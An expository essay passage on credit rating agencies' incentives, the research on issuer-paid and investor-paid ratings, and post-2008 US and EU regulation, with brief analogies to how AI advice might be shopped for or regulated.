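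Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. Its ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, roughly equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. As a result, investors accepted yields about 0.1 percentage points lower, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

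Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the result by looking at how the bonds later performed. It found that agencies predicted defaults more accurately and earlier after they adopted issuer-pays, relative to agencies that still charged investors. One possible reason is that issuers who pay also share information. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies take an issuer's private information into account only when the issuer pays for the rating. S&P might have been too strict before 1974 because it lacked this information.

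The pattern across bonds looks more like favouritism than better information, since S&P had no obvious reason to learn only about its more lucrative clients. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a higher fee can also pay for more analysis, and there is more to learn about a risky company than a safe one. Either way, the effect was a fifth of a rating category, far less than the fall from AAA to junk of most subprime securities from 2006, so the change of payer alone cannot account for the crisis.

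The effect is small partly because shopping rarely works for ordinary corporate bonds. S&P and Moody's have a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company that dislikes its S&P rating can refuse to pay for it, but S&P publishes it anyway. Issuers of mortgage securities had more power because the agencies could not rate those securities from public accounts. A bank could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information about the deal.

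### Two competitors with different customers

Fitch was a small agency in the corporate bond market until the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used this difference to study how S&P and Moody's responded. If competition improves ratings, their ratings should have become more accurate in the industries where Fitch grew most.

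Credit ratings became more generous and less accurate as Fitch's market share grew. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, which is one standard deviation, the average company's rating rose by 0.19 of a step, equivalent to one step for about one company in five. The estimate falls to about one company in nine when Becker and Milbourn compare each company with itself over time and adjust for its finances. The effect on individual bonds was smaller still, equivalent to one step for about one bond in 17. Companies with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating, benefited most.

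The effect on the usefulness of ratings was larger. Where Fitch had a low share (25th percentile), companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a high share (75th percentile), they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also became a weaker guide to the yields at which bonds traded.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, which corresponds to a lower *R* in the formula above. They do not blame ratings shopping, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all the bonds anyway.

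Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing or profits were booming and found that it did not. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's growth and higher ratings and showed that it is sensitive to how one adjusts for industry characteristics. Other research has found that the agencies' standards for corporate ratings became stricter over the same decades. This does not contradict Becker and Milbourn, who compared industries within the same year, but any loosening that Fitch caused was too weak to reverse the general trend. Their study also provides no direct evidence about mortgage securities, where Fitch was a substantial competitor from early on.

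Competition had the opposite effect when the new agency's customers were investors. Egan-Jones Ratings, a small American agency, sold its ratings to subscribers. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. The sample contained 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to CFA Institute's 2014 summary of the paper.

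Xia measured each company's risk of default with a standard financial model and checked how closely S&P's ratings followed it. The ratings became three times as responsive to that risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around each announcement, which suggests that the downgrades gave them more new information. S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings as well. Xia concludes that S&P was protecting its reputation, because a published warning from a rival makes a missed default more embarrassing.

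Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have added some just as investors were becoming worried about them. S&P might then have examined those companies more closely even without Egan-Jones's coverage. Xia ran several further tests of whether the coverage was the cause, but the evidence still comes from one small agency.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with the three large issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer large downgrades, but it also reversed them more often.

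These results are more compatible than they first appear. If Egan-Jones's presence makes S&P more careful, S&P may now be more accurate partly because of its investor-paid rival. Comparing the two agencies' current accuracy would not show that benefit.

### The case for charging issuers

The great advantage of the issuer-pays model is that anyone can read the ratings for free. A small pension fund sees the same grade as a large bank does, and journalists and academics can check the agency's record. When investors pay instead, those who can't afford a subscription either go without the ratings or copy them, and copying leaves the agency short of money.

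This free-rider problem is the strongest economic objection to a return to subscriptions. Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023) uses a model to show that investor-pays is efficient if the agency can make everyone who uses a rating pay for it. Otherwise, agencies produce too few ratings. In the model in Bongaerts's *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019), investor-paid agencies are more accurate than issuer-paid ones but never take over the market, partly because of free-riding. Bongaerts also counts their work as wasteful, because two agencies pay to investigate the same borrower. That conclusion would be weaker if the model gave more weight to the discipline that Xia found.

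The legal scholar Coffee (2010) prefers subscriptions because he thinks nobody can remove the agencies' conflicts of interest piecemeal. He accepts, however, that a subscription market would not develop without regulation.

Investors also have an interest in avoiding downgrades, because a fund that owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it and may have to sell if the bond becomes junk. According to Demos, by the time the agencies changed their payment model, large institutional investors were trying to prevent downgrades or get advance warning of them. An article from Competition Policy International includes the remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

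*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li that tested whether an investor's position can affect a rating. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit model and asked them to rate two companies. Some students learned that an important client of their agency owned the company's securities, and others learned that the client was betting against those securities. The first group gave higher ratings. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice it.

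Students in an experiment don't have an analyst's career to protect, so the result shows only that the temptation exists. A similar temptation could have arisen at Egan-Jones. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned the firm for misstatements in its application to register as an NRSRO. Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions, but its staff knew some clients' holdings. On at least three occasions that information reached Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst.

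Even so, the two conflicts differ. Issuers all want higher ratings, so their pressure on an agency always goes in the same direction. Subscribers can want different ratings, because some own a bond while others are betting against it or deciding whether to buy. Their pressures partly cancel if the agency has many clients of similar size, but much less if most of its income comes from a few large funds that own the same bonds.

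### Who chooses the judge

S&P's ratings apparently got worse when it faced new competition from Fitch, but better when it faced new competition from Egan-Jones. Fitch competed for issuers, who could reward an agency for being lenient, while Egan-Jones's subscribers paid to hear about risks that S&P had missed. Who chose between the agencies mattered more than how many there were. Competition can make judgements more lenient when the people or firms being judged choose who judges them.

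As with credit ratings, an AI provider's incentives depend on who chooses the product. A lender choosing a model to assess loan applicants has a reason to want an accurate one, but if the applicants could choose, AI providers would have a reason to compete on leniency.

Selection can distort advice even when no provider does anything of the kind. Suppose a manager who wants approval for a project asks five AI models how sound it is and shows the board only the most favourable answer. If the models' errors are like those in the table, a project worth 70 reaches the board with an average score of 79.4. The manager may not even need five models, because one model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking again can't change an error that the model makes every time, but the manager can still pick the most favourable answer when the answers vary. To correct for this, the board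 would have to know how many times the manager asked and what the other answers were.

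## Rules imposed on the agencies after 2008

Congress began to regulate the rating agencies shortly before the mortgage ratings collapsed. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 finally defined the term NRSRO and told the SEC to register the agencies that qualified. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis, added rules on conflicts of interest, internal controls, disclosure and legal liability. The European Union passed its first rules in 2009. These laws left issuers paying for ratings and, with few exceptions, choosing the agency. The new rules therefore had to make agencies rate strictly even though doing so could still lose them business.

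### Examining the process but not the rating

SEC staff must examine every registered agency at least once a year. They read a sample of rating files, check whether the agency followed its own methods, review how it handles conflicts of interest, and send it a letter listing what to fix. They can also refer a case for enforcement.

US law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff explained in their January 2025 report that examiners therefore do not assess the quality of methods, models or ratings, and that registration is not a "seal of approval".

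Suppose an agency's published method for the ten-loan pool assumes that defaults are independent. An examiner can check that the analysts applied the method, that the agency's board approved it and that the rating committee kept records, but can't object that house prices might fall everywhere at once. The agency can pass the check even if the senior tranche is six times as risky as the method implies.

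There are good reasons for the ban. If the SEC corrected ratings, investors might treat the remaining ones as government-approved and check them even less. Governments are also rated borrowers. S&P downgraded US government debt in August 2011, which would have been harder if a US regulator could overrule its methods. But the ban means the SEC does not check the kind of assumption that failed in 2008. The SEC staff say that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves, yet many investors use ratings to avoid that work.

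The January 2025 report lists 25 findings at eight of the ten registered agencies, from examinations that mostly covered ratings activity in 2023. The staff classed three as material, meaning the problem could undermine a rating's quality or objectivity, or may amount to fraud. In one, an analyst at a large agency voted on a company's rating while owning the company's securities. The agency reported this itself and later dismissed the analyst. In another, a medium-sized agency failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, even though several rating committees reviewed the case.

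Analysts may depart from a model, but the agency must record why. The staff found that a large agency gave an asset-backed security a rating that differed materially from the one its model implied, and kept no record of the reason. The staff did not class this finding as material, but the departure resembles the adjustments that enlarged AAA tranches before 2008.

Examiners have found similar faults for years. Carrier Management (2013), citing the SEC's third annual examination report, reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that failure to follow published criteria was still a notable finding five years later. These repeated findings suggest that agencies need continuing inspection to keep to their own procedures. They do not prove that examinations are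 useless, because staff look at new files each year and say that agencies have fixed most of the earlier problems.

The emphasis on procedure also affects enforcement. The SEC can punish an agency for failing to keep records, but not for an honest rating that turns out to be badly wrong. In September 2024, six agencies, including the three large ones, settled SEC charges that they had failed to keep electronic messages about ratings.

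A regulator of AI providers would have to make the same choice. It could confirm that a provider tested its model and kept the results, but not check whether the model leaves refinancing off a council's list of options.

### Sales staff and dominant clients

Since 2014, an SEC rule has barred anyone who takes part in selling an agency's ratings from helping to decide them or to develop rating methods. The same restriction applies to analysts who are influenced by sales considerations. The rule is meant to keep analysts from thinking about the fee when they rate a security.

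The third material finding in the January 2025 report concerned this rule. A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that the comment was an attempt to influence the ratings, but sent the employee a warning letter. Pressure on analysts can also come from how their performance is measured. A year earlier, examiners had criticised a small agency for a system that encouraged analysts to work as fast as possible, regardless of quality.

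A 2007 SEC rule also bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasoned that a client of that size could have substantial influence because losing it would badly hurt the agency. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency's concern for its reputation restrains it less when it has large clients, for the same reason.

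The 10% limit applies to an agency's whole revenue, so it is loose for the largest agencies. Moody's rating business earned $2.9 billion from outside customers in 2023, so a single client could pay it almost $290 million a year without reaching the limit. About a dozen banks arranged most of the mortgage deals before 2008, and none of them would necessarily have reached it.

Suppose a hypothetical agency earns $1 billion, including $400 million from rating mortgage securities for five banks. Each bank pays $80 million, or 8% of the agency's revenue, which is under the rule's 10% limit. But if one bank leaves, the mortgage team loses a fifth of its income, which may worry the head of that team more than the effect on the firm's total. An agency that earns $20 million, by contrast, reaches the limit when one client pays it $2 million. A rule meant to prevent dependence on any one client is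 therefore hardest on new agencies, which have few clients.

### Giving outsiders the data

In 2009, the SEC added a data-sharing requirement to Rule 17g-5, its conflict-of-interest rule, to stop banks from blocking unwelcome ratings by withholding information. When a bank hires an agency to rate a structured security, such as a mortgage security or CDO, it has to put the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other NRSROs can use the information to publish ratings that nobody requested.

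In the shopping example, an agency that the bank passed over could use the shared data to publish its 60 anyway. But agencies have published few of these unsolicited ratings, which take as much work as any other, earn no fee, and may annoy a bank that could hire the agency next time. The SEC also exempted many deals outside the United States from the data-sharing requirement. Its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists extensions of a temporary exemption in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2017.

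Agencies must also publish their rating histories and standard statistics on how the ratings performed, so anyone can check how often an agency's AAA securities defaulted or were downgraded. But one large agency left out a significant number of ratings in one category for several years, according to the January 2025 report. Even a complete history would not show the ratings that issuers avoided by shopping among agencies.

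AI providers could not publish a similar history of their advice, because most of it is private and each client asks slightly different questions. The closest substitute would be a fixed set of questions that an outside body asks each new version of a model, with the answers published in full.

### Making agencies liable

Investors who lost money on AAA securities found it hard to sue the agencies. American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. The agencies were also exempt from a law on public offerings. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement, and any accountant or other expert whose work appears in it must consent. If that work is misleading, investors can sue the expert, who is liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the work was accurate. The SEC's Rule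 436(g) did not count ratings by nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) as expert work.

Dodd-Frank repealed Rule 436(g) in July 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in registration statements. But SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose a rating in those statements if the sale depended on it. An issuer in that position could not legally include the rating or leave it out, so new public offerings of these securities stopped.

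SEC staff ended the freeze almost immediately. In a letter to Ford's finance company, which funded car loans with such securities, they said they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. The relief was meant to last six months, but the staff extended it indefinitely. Investors kept using ratings they found elsewhere, and the agencies avoided expert liability.

Congress had made the agencies liable for a service that the market needed but that they could refuse to provide. A law that made AI providers liable for advice to banks could create the same problem. A provider could forbid that use in its terms of service, and banks might then press regulators to relax the law.

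The large American settlements came from government lawsuits. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its pre-crisis ratings. It did not admit to breaking the law, but acknowledged that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model depended partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million and acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some products without telling the public. At 2023 levels, S&P's rating revenue would cover its settlement in about five months, and Moody's would cover its own in less than four.

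S&P had also settled a case about its conduct after the crisis. In January 2015 it agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and to stop rating some commercial mortgage-backed securities for a year. The SEC had accused it of publishing one method for rating these securities in 2011 while using a looser one. The SEC could act because S&P had misdescribed its method, whether or not the looser method was sound.

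An Australian court went further and ruled on the rating itself. In 2006 local councils in New South Wales bought complex notes created by the bank ABN AMRO and rated AAA by S&P. The notes were a bet on the creditworthiness of large companies, designed to increase the bet after losses. The councils lost more than 90% of their money. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot held that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. S&P had relied on the bank's figure for market volatility instead of calculating its own. She also held that S&P owed the investors a duty of care, even though they had no contract with it. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014.

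A judge can decide that a method was too poor for a competent firm to use, which the SEC may not do. But the councils waited years for a ruling on one small product, and a court can act only after someone has lost money. Liability may still deter careless work on the next product. It helps less against an error that every agency makes, because an agency can argue that a competent firm would have made the same assumption.

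### A board to choose the agency

The most direct measure against ratings shopping was an amendment by Senator Al Franken, co-sponsored by Roger Wicker, which the Senate approved 64 to 35 in May 2010. It would have created a board under the SEC, with a majority of investor representatives, to choose the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have hired further agencies afterwards. The board could have assigned work at random or given more of it to agencies with better records.

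In the earlier two-agency example, a board that picked one of the agencies at random would have lowered the average published score from 75 to the true value of 70, and the share of securities with an undeserved AAA from three quarters to half. Assignment removes the bias from ratings shopping and an agency's fear that a low score will lose it the deal, but it does not correct the agencies' own mistakes. It would have done little about the assumption that house prices would not fall nationwide, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch all underestimated that risk.

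The final law replaced the amendment with a requirement that the SEC study the question. If the SEC then judged an assignment system necessary or appropriate, it had to create one, using Franken's design unless it found a better one. The resulting *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, dated December 2012 in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, compared assignment with several other arrangements, including the data-sharing requirement and new ways of paying agencies. It recommended none of them and proposed a public discussion instead. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 but never wrote an assignment rule.

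The law gave the SEC discretion, and the SEC had reasons to hesitate about assignment. An agency that receives work at random has less reason to spend money on accuracy. Rewarding accuracy solves that problem only if the board can measure accuracy, and defaults on highly rated securities take years to appear. Almost none of S&P's AAA mortgage securities had defaulted when the mass downgrades began, so a board that used default rates would still have been rewarding S&P. Investors might also have treated a public board's choice of agency as a guarantee. Supporters of the amendment could reply that random assignment is still better than the way issuers choose agencies now.

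The idea is easy to apply to AI on a small scale. A manager who runs the search can collect five AI assessments and show the board only the most favorable one. If the board's secretary picks the model and the wording in advance, and the first answer goes into the board's papers, the manager can no longer choose among assessments.

### The European rules

The European Union gave its securities regulator, ESMA, direct supervision of rating agencies in 2011. ESMA registers and inspects agencies and can fine them. In 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million over conflicts of interest involving the firm's shareholders.

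EU law also forbids authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. However, it requires methods to be rigorous and validated against past experience, so ESMA can ask whether an agency has tested its method. This is a modest improvement on the American rules, but the agencies' subprime assumptions would have passed a test against the 2001 recession, because house prices were still rising then.

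Several EU rules from 2013 affect who rates a security. One requires issuers of resecuritisations, such as CDOs built from mortgage securities, to change agencies after four years. It is meant to stop an agency from becoming too attached to a client and to give smaller agencies a chance to win business. But it covers only resecuritisations, which few issuers were making after the crisis.

Issuers of structured securities in the EU also need ratings from at least two agencies. This reduces shopping but doesn't end it. Suppose the bank consults three agencies about the security worth 70, each equally likely to score it 10 points too high or too low, and publishes the best two scores. Both scores are 80 half the time, one is 80 and the other 60 three-eighths of the time, and both are 60 one-eighth of the time, so the average is 0.5 × 80 + 0.375 × 70 + 0.125 × 60 = 73.75. If the bank published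 only the best score, the average would be 77.5. The two-rating rule therefore halves the bias in this case, and would remove it if the bank could consult only two agencies.

EU agencies must also disclose which issuers came to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then went elsewhere. Investors can therefore see that an agency reviewed a deal but wasn't hired to rate it, though they don't see its preliminary rating. The rule addresses the secrecy that Moody's president described before the crisis.

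An investor in the EU can claim damages from an agency that breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. The investor must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating. An agency that follows the rules but makes an ordinary mistake is not liable, so this liability is narrower than the duty of care in the Bathurst case.

### Whether ratings became more accurate

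In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the American reforms, adjusting for the companies' finances. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not soon default. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

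Their explanation is that the agencies became more anxious to protect their reputations. When a company defaults, everyone can see that its rating was too high, but few people notice when a company that survives was rated too low. An agency that expects blame and lawsuits therefore has a reason to rate everyone more harshly. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share, which is where, according to Becker and Milbourn's theory, S&P and Moody's had the most reputation to protect.

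An invented example shows why this is not necessarily a failure. An agency covers 1,000 companies, in three groups:

| Companies | Chance of default | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 200 | 7% | 14 |
| 700 | 1% | 7 |

If the agency rates only the first group as junk, it catches 20 of the 41 expected defaults, and 80% of its junk ratings are false warnings. If it also rates the second group as junk for fear of blame, it catches 34 defaults, but 89% of its junk ratings are false warnings, so each one is less informative. A pension fund that wants to avoid defaults may prefer the harsher agency, but a sound company in the second group pays more to borrow.

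The study also measures how agencies responded to the threat of regulation more than to the finished rules. Most of the SEC's Dodd-Frank rules for agencies date from August 2014, after the period that Dimitrov and colleagues examined, and the SEC staff had already neutralised the repeal of Rule 436(g). Dodd-Frank affected all the large agencies at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the recovery after the recession, although Dimitrov and colleagues tested for the business cycle and found that it did not explain their results. They also studied corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up much better in the crisis than those of mortgage securities.

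Ed deHaan's *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before, although investors relied on them less. The two studies use different measures of quality, and neither isolates the effect of any one reform. The evidence does not show that the new rules made ratings more accurate, and it is weakest for ratings of structured securities, which the reforms were mainly meant to fix.

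AI providers may respond to blame as Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies did. A provider that expects complaints about every missed risk can have its model list thirty risks for every loan. The model will miss fewer risks, but a credit committee will learn less from seeing a given risk on the list.

### Twenty years of the same three firms

Congress also wanted more competition. The three large agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. They earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023.

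The overall share hides large differences, because more than three quarters of all ratings are of government debt. The table uses end-of-2023 figures from the January 2025 report.

| Type of borrower or security | Share of all ratings | Held by the three large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Asset-backed securities | 8.8% | 67.2% |
| Financial institutions | 7.4% | 88.6% |
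| Companies | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| Insurers | 1.0% | 58.6% |
| Everything except government | 23.2% | 78.6% |

Smaller agencies have gained most in mortgage securities, the market that failed. DBRS rated 44% of US mortgage securities issued in 2023, by value, and the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated 41%, compared with 70% for Fitch, 11% for S&P and 7% for Moody's. The shares total more than 100% because a deal often has several ratings. Issuers chose the agencies, so it is unclear from these figures whether the smaller ones offered better analysis or easier grades. Fitch's earlier growth in corporate bond ratings is a reason for caution.

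Elsewhere, habit protects the large agencies. Many investment mandates and bond indices specify which agencies' ratings count, often by name, so an issuer gains little from hiring an unknown one. The costs of meeting Dodd-Frank's requirements may also keep new agencies out, as the SEC acknowledged in 2014.

### Egan-Jones and the price of entry

The SEC's actions against Egan-Jones, the small agency whose subscriber-paid ratings seem to have made S&P more careful, show how quality rules and competition can conflict. The misstatements that led to the firm's 2013 sanction included a false claim that it had rated asset-backed and government securities since 1995, according to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013). The firm lost its registration for both classes and could reapply after 18 months. In a 2022 settlement, the SEC found that the firm had wilfully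 broken the 10% rule, and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings before the end of the year. The fees would have taken that client above the limit of 10% of the firm's revenue, so Egan-Jones asked for an exemption. The SEC (2026) refused on 23 March. It had exempted other small agencies, including KBRA in 2011, when KBRA was entering a commercial mortgage market with few issuers. KBRA's ratings there were public, and other agencies often rated the same deals. Egan-Jones, however, already had a varied business, and much of it was private ratings that only the client and selected investors see, so outsiders could not tell whether an important client was getting favourable treatment.

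This distinction is reasonable, but the comparison also shows how much the rule can affect an entrant. KBRA had said that the limit would seriously constrain its ability to compete with the large agencies, and the SEC extended KBRA's exemption twice. By 2023 KBRA was rating 63% of US commercial mortgage securities by value, excluding those issued by government-backed agencies. If the regulator had applied the limit strictly from the start, the large agencies might have had one fewer competitor.

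On the same day, the SEC opened proceedings on Egan-Jones's application to rate asset-backed and government securities again. The SEC (2026) questioned when the firm had begun issuing such ratings, whether the required certificates from large investors were valid, and whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) covered the firm's reply.

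The last question is fair, given published staffing figures. Egan-Jones reported 20 credit analysts, including supervisors, and 14,249 outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, or about 710 ratings per analyst. DBRS and KBRA each had about 125 per analyst. The comparison is rough because some ratings take much less work than others.

In its March statement, Egan-Jones pointed to the large agencies' market shares and crisis record. This is a fair complaint about the market, because Moody's and S&P kept their registrations after failures that did far more damage than anything Egan-Jones has done, but it does not address the SEC's doubts about the firm's own resources. The SEC declined the application on 12 August. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to be able to address any concerns and could continue to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions.

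The SEC decides whether to register an agency by checking that it has the resources and controls to do the job. Because the SEC is barred from judging the substance of ratings, it can't consider whether the agency's ratings are better than those of the incumbents. It could therefore reject a small agency with accurate ratings and weak administration but register a large, well-administered one with poor ratings. More business for Egan-Jones also wouldn't necessarily put more pressure on S&P. Xia's evidence came from ratings that subscribers could read and compare with S&P's, whereas private ratings that S&P never sees can't put the same pressure on it.

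## Taking ratings out of the rules, and what insurers used instead

Congress also tried to make credit ratings matter less. If banks and funds no longer had to consult them, an inflated AAA would do less damage and issuers would have less reason to pay for one. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its regulations with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. Federal banking rules changed as a result, but many investors' own rules still name the same rating agencies. Section 939A did not bind state insurance regulators, but they had already begun experimenting with ways to replace ratings.

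### A bank rule without ratings

Congress required federal agencies to remove all references to ratings, whereas the Financial Stability Board, in principles published three months later, asked governments to remove them only "wherever possible". The agencies responded to the law in very different ways. *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* (Mollengarden, 2018) compares the wording of rules at five agencies before and after the law. The derivatives regulator deleted a ratings test without replacing it. The credit union regulator replaced a mention of rating agencies' reports with "external assessments of creditworthiness", a phrase that still covers ratings. Seven years after the law passed, the bank deposit insurer had yet to amend one of its rules.

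The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made a more serious attempt. Its old rule generally treated a bond as investment grade if two agencies, or the only agency that had rated it, placed it in their top four categories. The OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings in the Regulations* (2012) instead requires the bank to determine for itself that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment. A bank may still consider ratings, but an investment-grade rating is no longer enough on its own.

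The OCC also made banks reassess the bonds they already owned. Two commenters wanted an exemption for those bonds, but the OCC refused because some structured securities had up to 30 years left to run. The OCC thus avoided S&P's 2006 mistake of not retesting old ratings.

Mollengarden finds the new definition nearly circular because it defines an adequate capacity to repay as a low risk of default and an expectation of repayment. Two careful banks could apply it to the same bond and disagree. But that may be an advantage, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes than if both relied on the same rating.

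The burden fell most heavily on small institutions. The rule applied to 599 small national banks and 284 small savings associations, each with assets of $175 million or less. The OCC did not estimate the cost per bank. It argued that banks had always needed to supplement ratings with their own research, so most already had the necessary processes. But in the same document it acknowledged that banks had bought many of their securities "with heavy reliance on credit ratings", which suggests that some banks had new work to do.

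A rough calculation shows why reviewing bonds is a greater burden for small banks relative to their assets. Suppose a proper review of a bond takes four hours a year. A small bank that owns 50 bonds would need 200 hours, or about five weeks of one employee's time. A bank with 100 times the assets might own 500 bonds and need 2,000 hours, which is ten times the work for 100 times the assets. And if all 883 small institutions owned the same bond, they would spend 3,532 hours a year repeating a review that one analyst could do for all of them in four hours.

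Rating agencies exist to avoid this duplication. The OCC still let banks use analysis from third parties, including the rating agencies' own projections. Mollengarden calls the idea behind Section 939A "mandatory self-reliance" and doubts that a law can compel independence in complex financial transactions. The OCC rule partly supports that doubt, because it can make a bank keep a file explaining each purchase, but the reasoning in the file may still come from someone else.

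### Private rules that name the same agencies

Section 939A applied to federal regulations, not to private contracts. Many investment mandates still require a bond to have a rating from S&P, Moody's or, in some cases, Fitch. Sibthorpe's *Finishing What Congress Started* gives several examples. The iBoxx bond indices, which S&P owns, recognise only ratings from the three large agencies. So do several investment programmes at CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States. Similar restrictions at state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion of assets. Even the Federal Reserve at first accepted only the three agencies' ratings when it set up programmes to support corporate credit during the pandemic.

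These rules reinforce each other. An index-tracking fund needs bonds that qualify for the index, so issuers hire agencies whose ratings count towards qualification, and the fund has no reason to change its mandate. A single fund that added a smaller agency to its list would gain little, because few issuers use it.

Sibthorpe works for Morningstar DBRS, which would gain business if the restrictions were removed. By Sibthorpe's count, S&P had rated 94% of US public investment-grade corporate bonds at the end of 2024, and Moody's had rated 99%. These figures do not show how much the mandates contribute to that coverage, because both agencies rate nearly every such bond as a matter of policy.

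The persistence of private rules is hard to reconcile with Partnoy's theory that the agencies owed their profits to a "regulatory license". If the licence fully explained their profits, the agencies should have lost much of their business once federal regulators withdrew it, but the three large agencies still earned more than nine-tenths of the industry's revenue in 2023. This test is imperfect, because investors may have written their mandates under the old regulations and because insurance regulators still rely on ratings. But it suggests that a gatekeeper can keep its position through habit and contracts after losing its legal privileges.

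AI providers have no legal privileges to lose, but they could gain private ones if lenders began to require a report from a particular model, or if a professional body named one in its standards. It would be easier to prevent such requirements than to remove them later.

### How PIMCO's estimates set insurers' capital

States regulate insurance in the United States, and their regulators set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC assigns each bond that an insurer owns to a risk category, called a designation. The worse the designation, the more capital the insurer must have. Designations usually followed credit ratings, so the mass downgrades of mortgage securities threatened to raise insurers' capital requirements sharply in the middle of the crisis.

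In 2009 the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee. It hired PIMCO, a large bond investor, to estimate the losses on each security, and later gave the work to BlackRock, another asset manager. The regulators chose and paid the supplier, so an issuer could not shop for a better estimate. But PIMCO and BlackRock both invest in bonds for clients, which creates a different possible conflict of interest. Neither was a registered rating agency, so the SEC's rules on agencies' conflicts did not apply to these estimates.

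An insurer's capital requirement depended on both the estimate of a security's expected payments and its book price, the value at which the insurer recorded it in its accounts. A security received a poor designation if its book price was well above the expected payments. It received a good one if the insurer had bought it cheaply or had already written the book price down to the expected payments.

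Suppose three insurers each paid $100 for the same security and have written it down by different amounts. The model's estimate is that the security will pay back $70. The capital charges below are invented and simplified.

| Book price | Expected shortfall | Capital charge | Capital required | Write-down plus capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $30 | 30% | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $80 | $10 | 10% | $8.00 | $28.00 |
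| $70 | $0 | 0.5% | $0.35 | $30.35 |

This has some logic, because an insurer that has already recorded a $30 loss has less left to lose than one that still records the security at $100. A rating doesn't reflect this difference, since it is the same for every owner.

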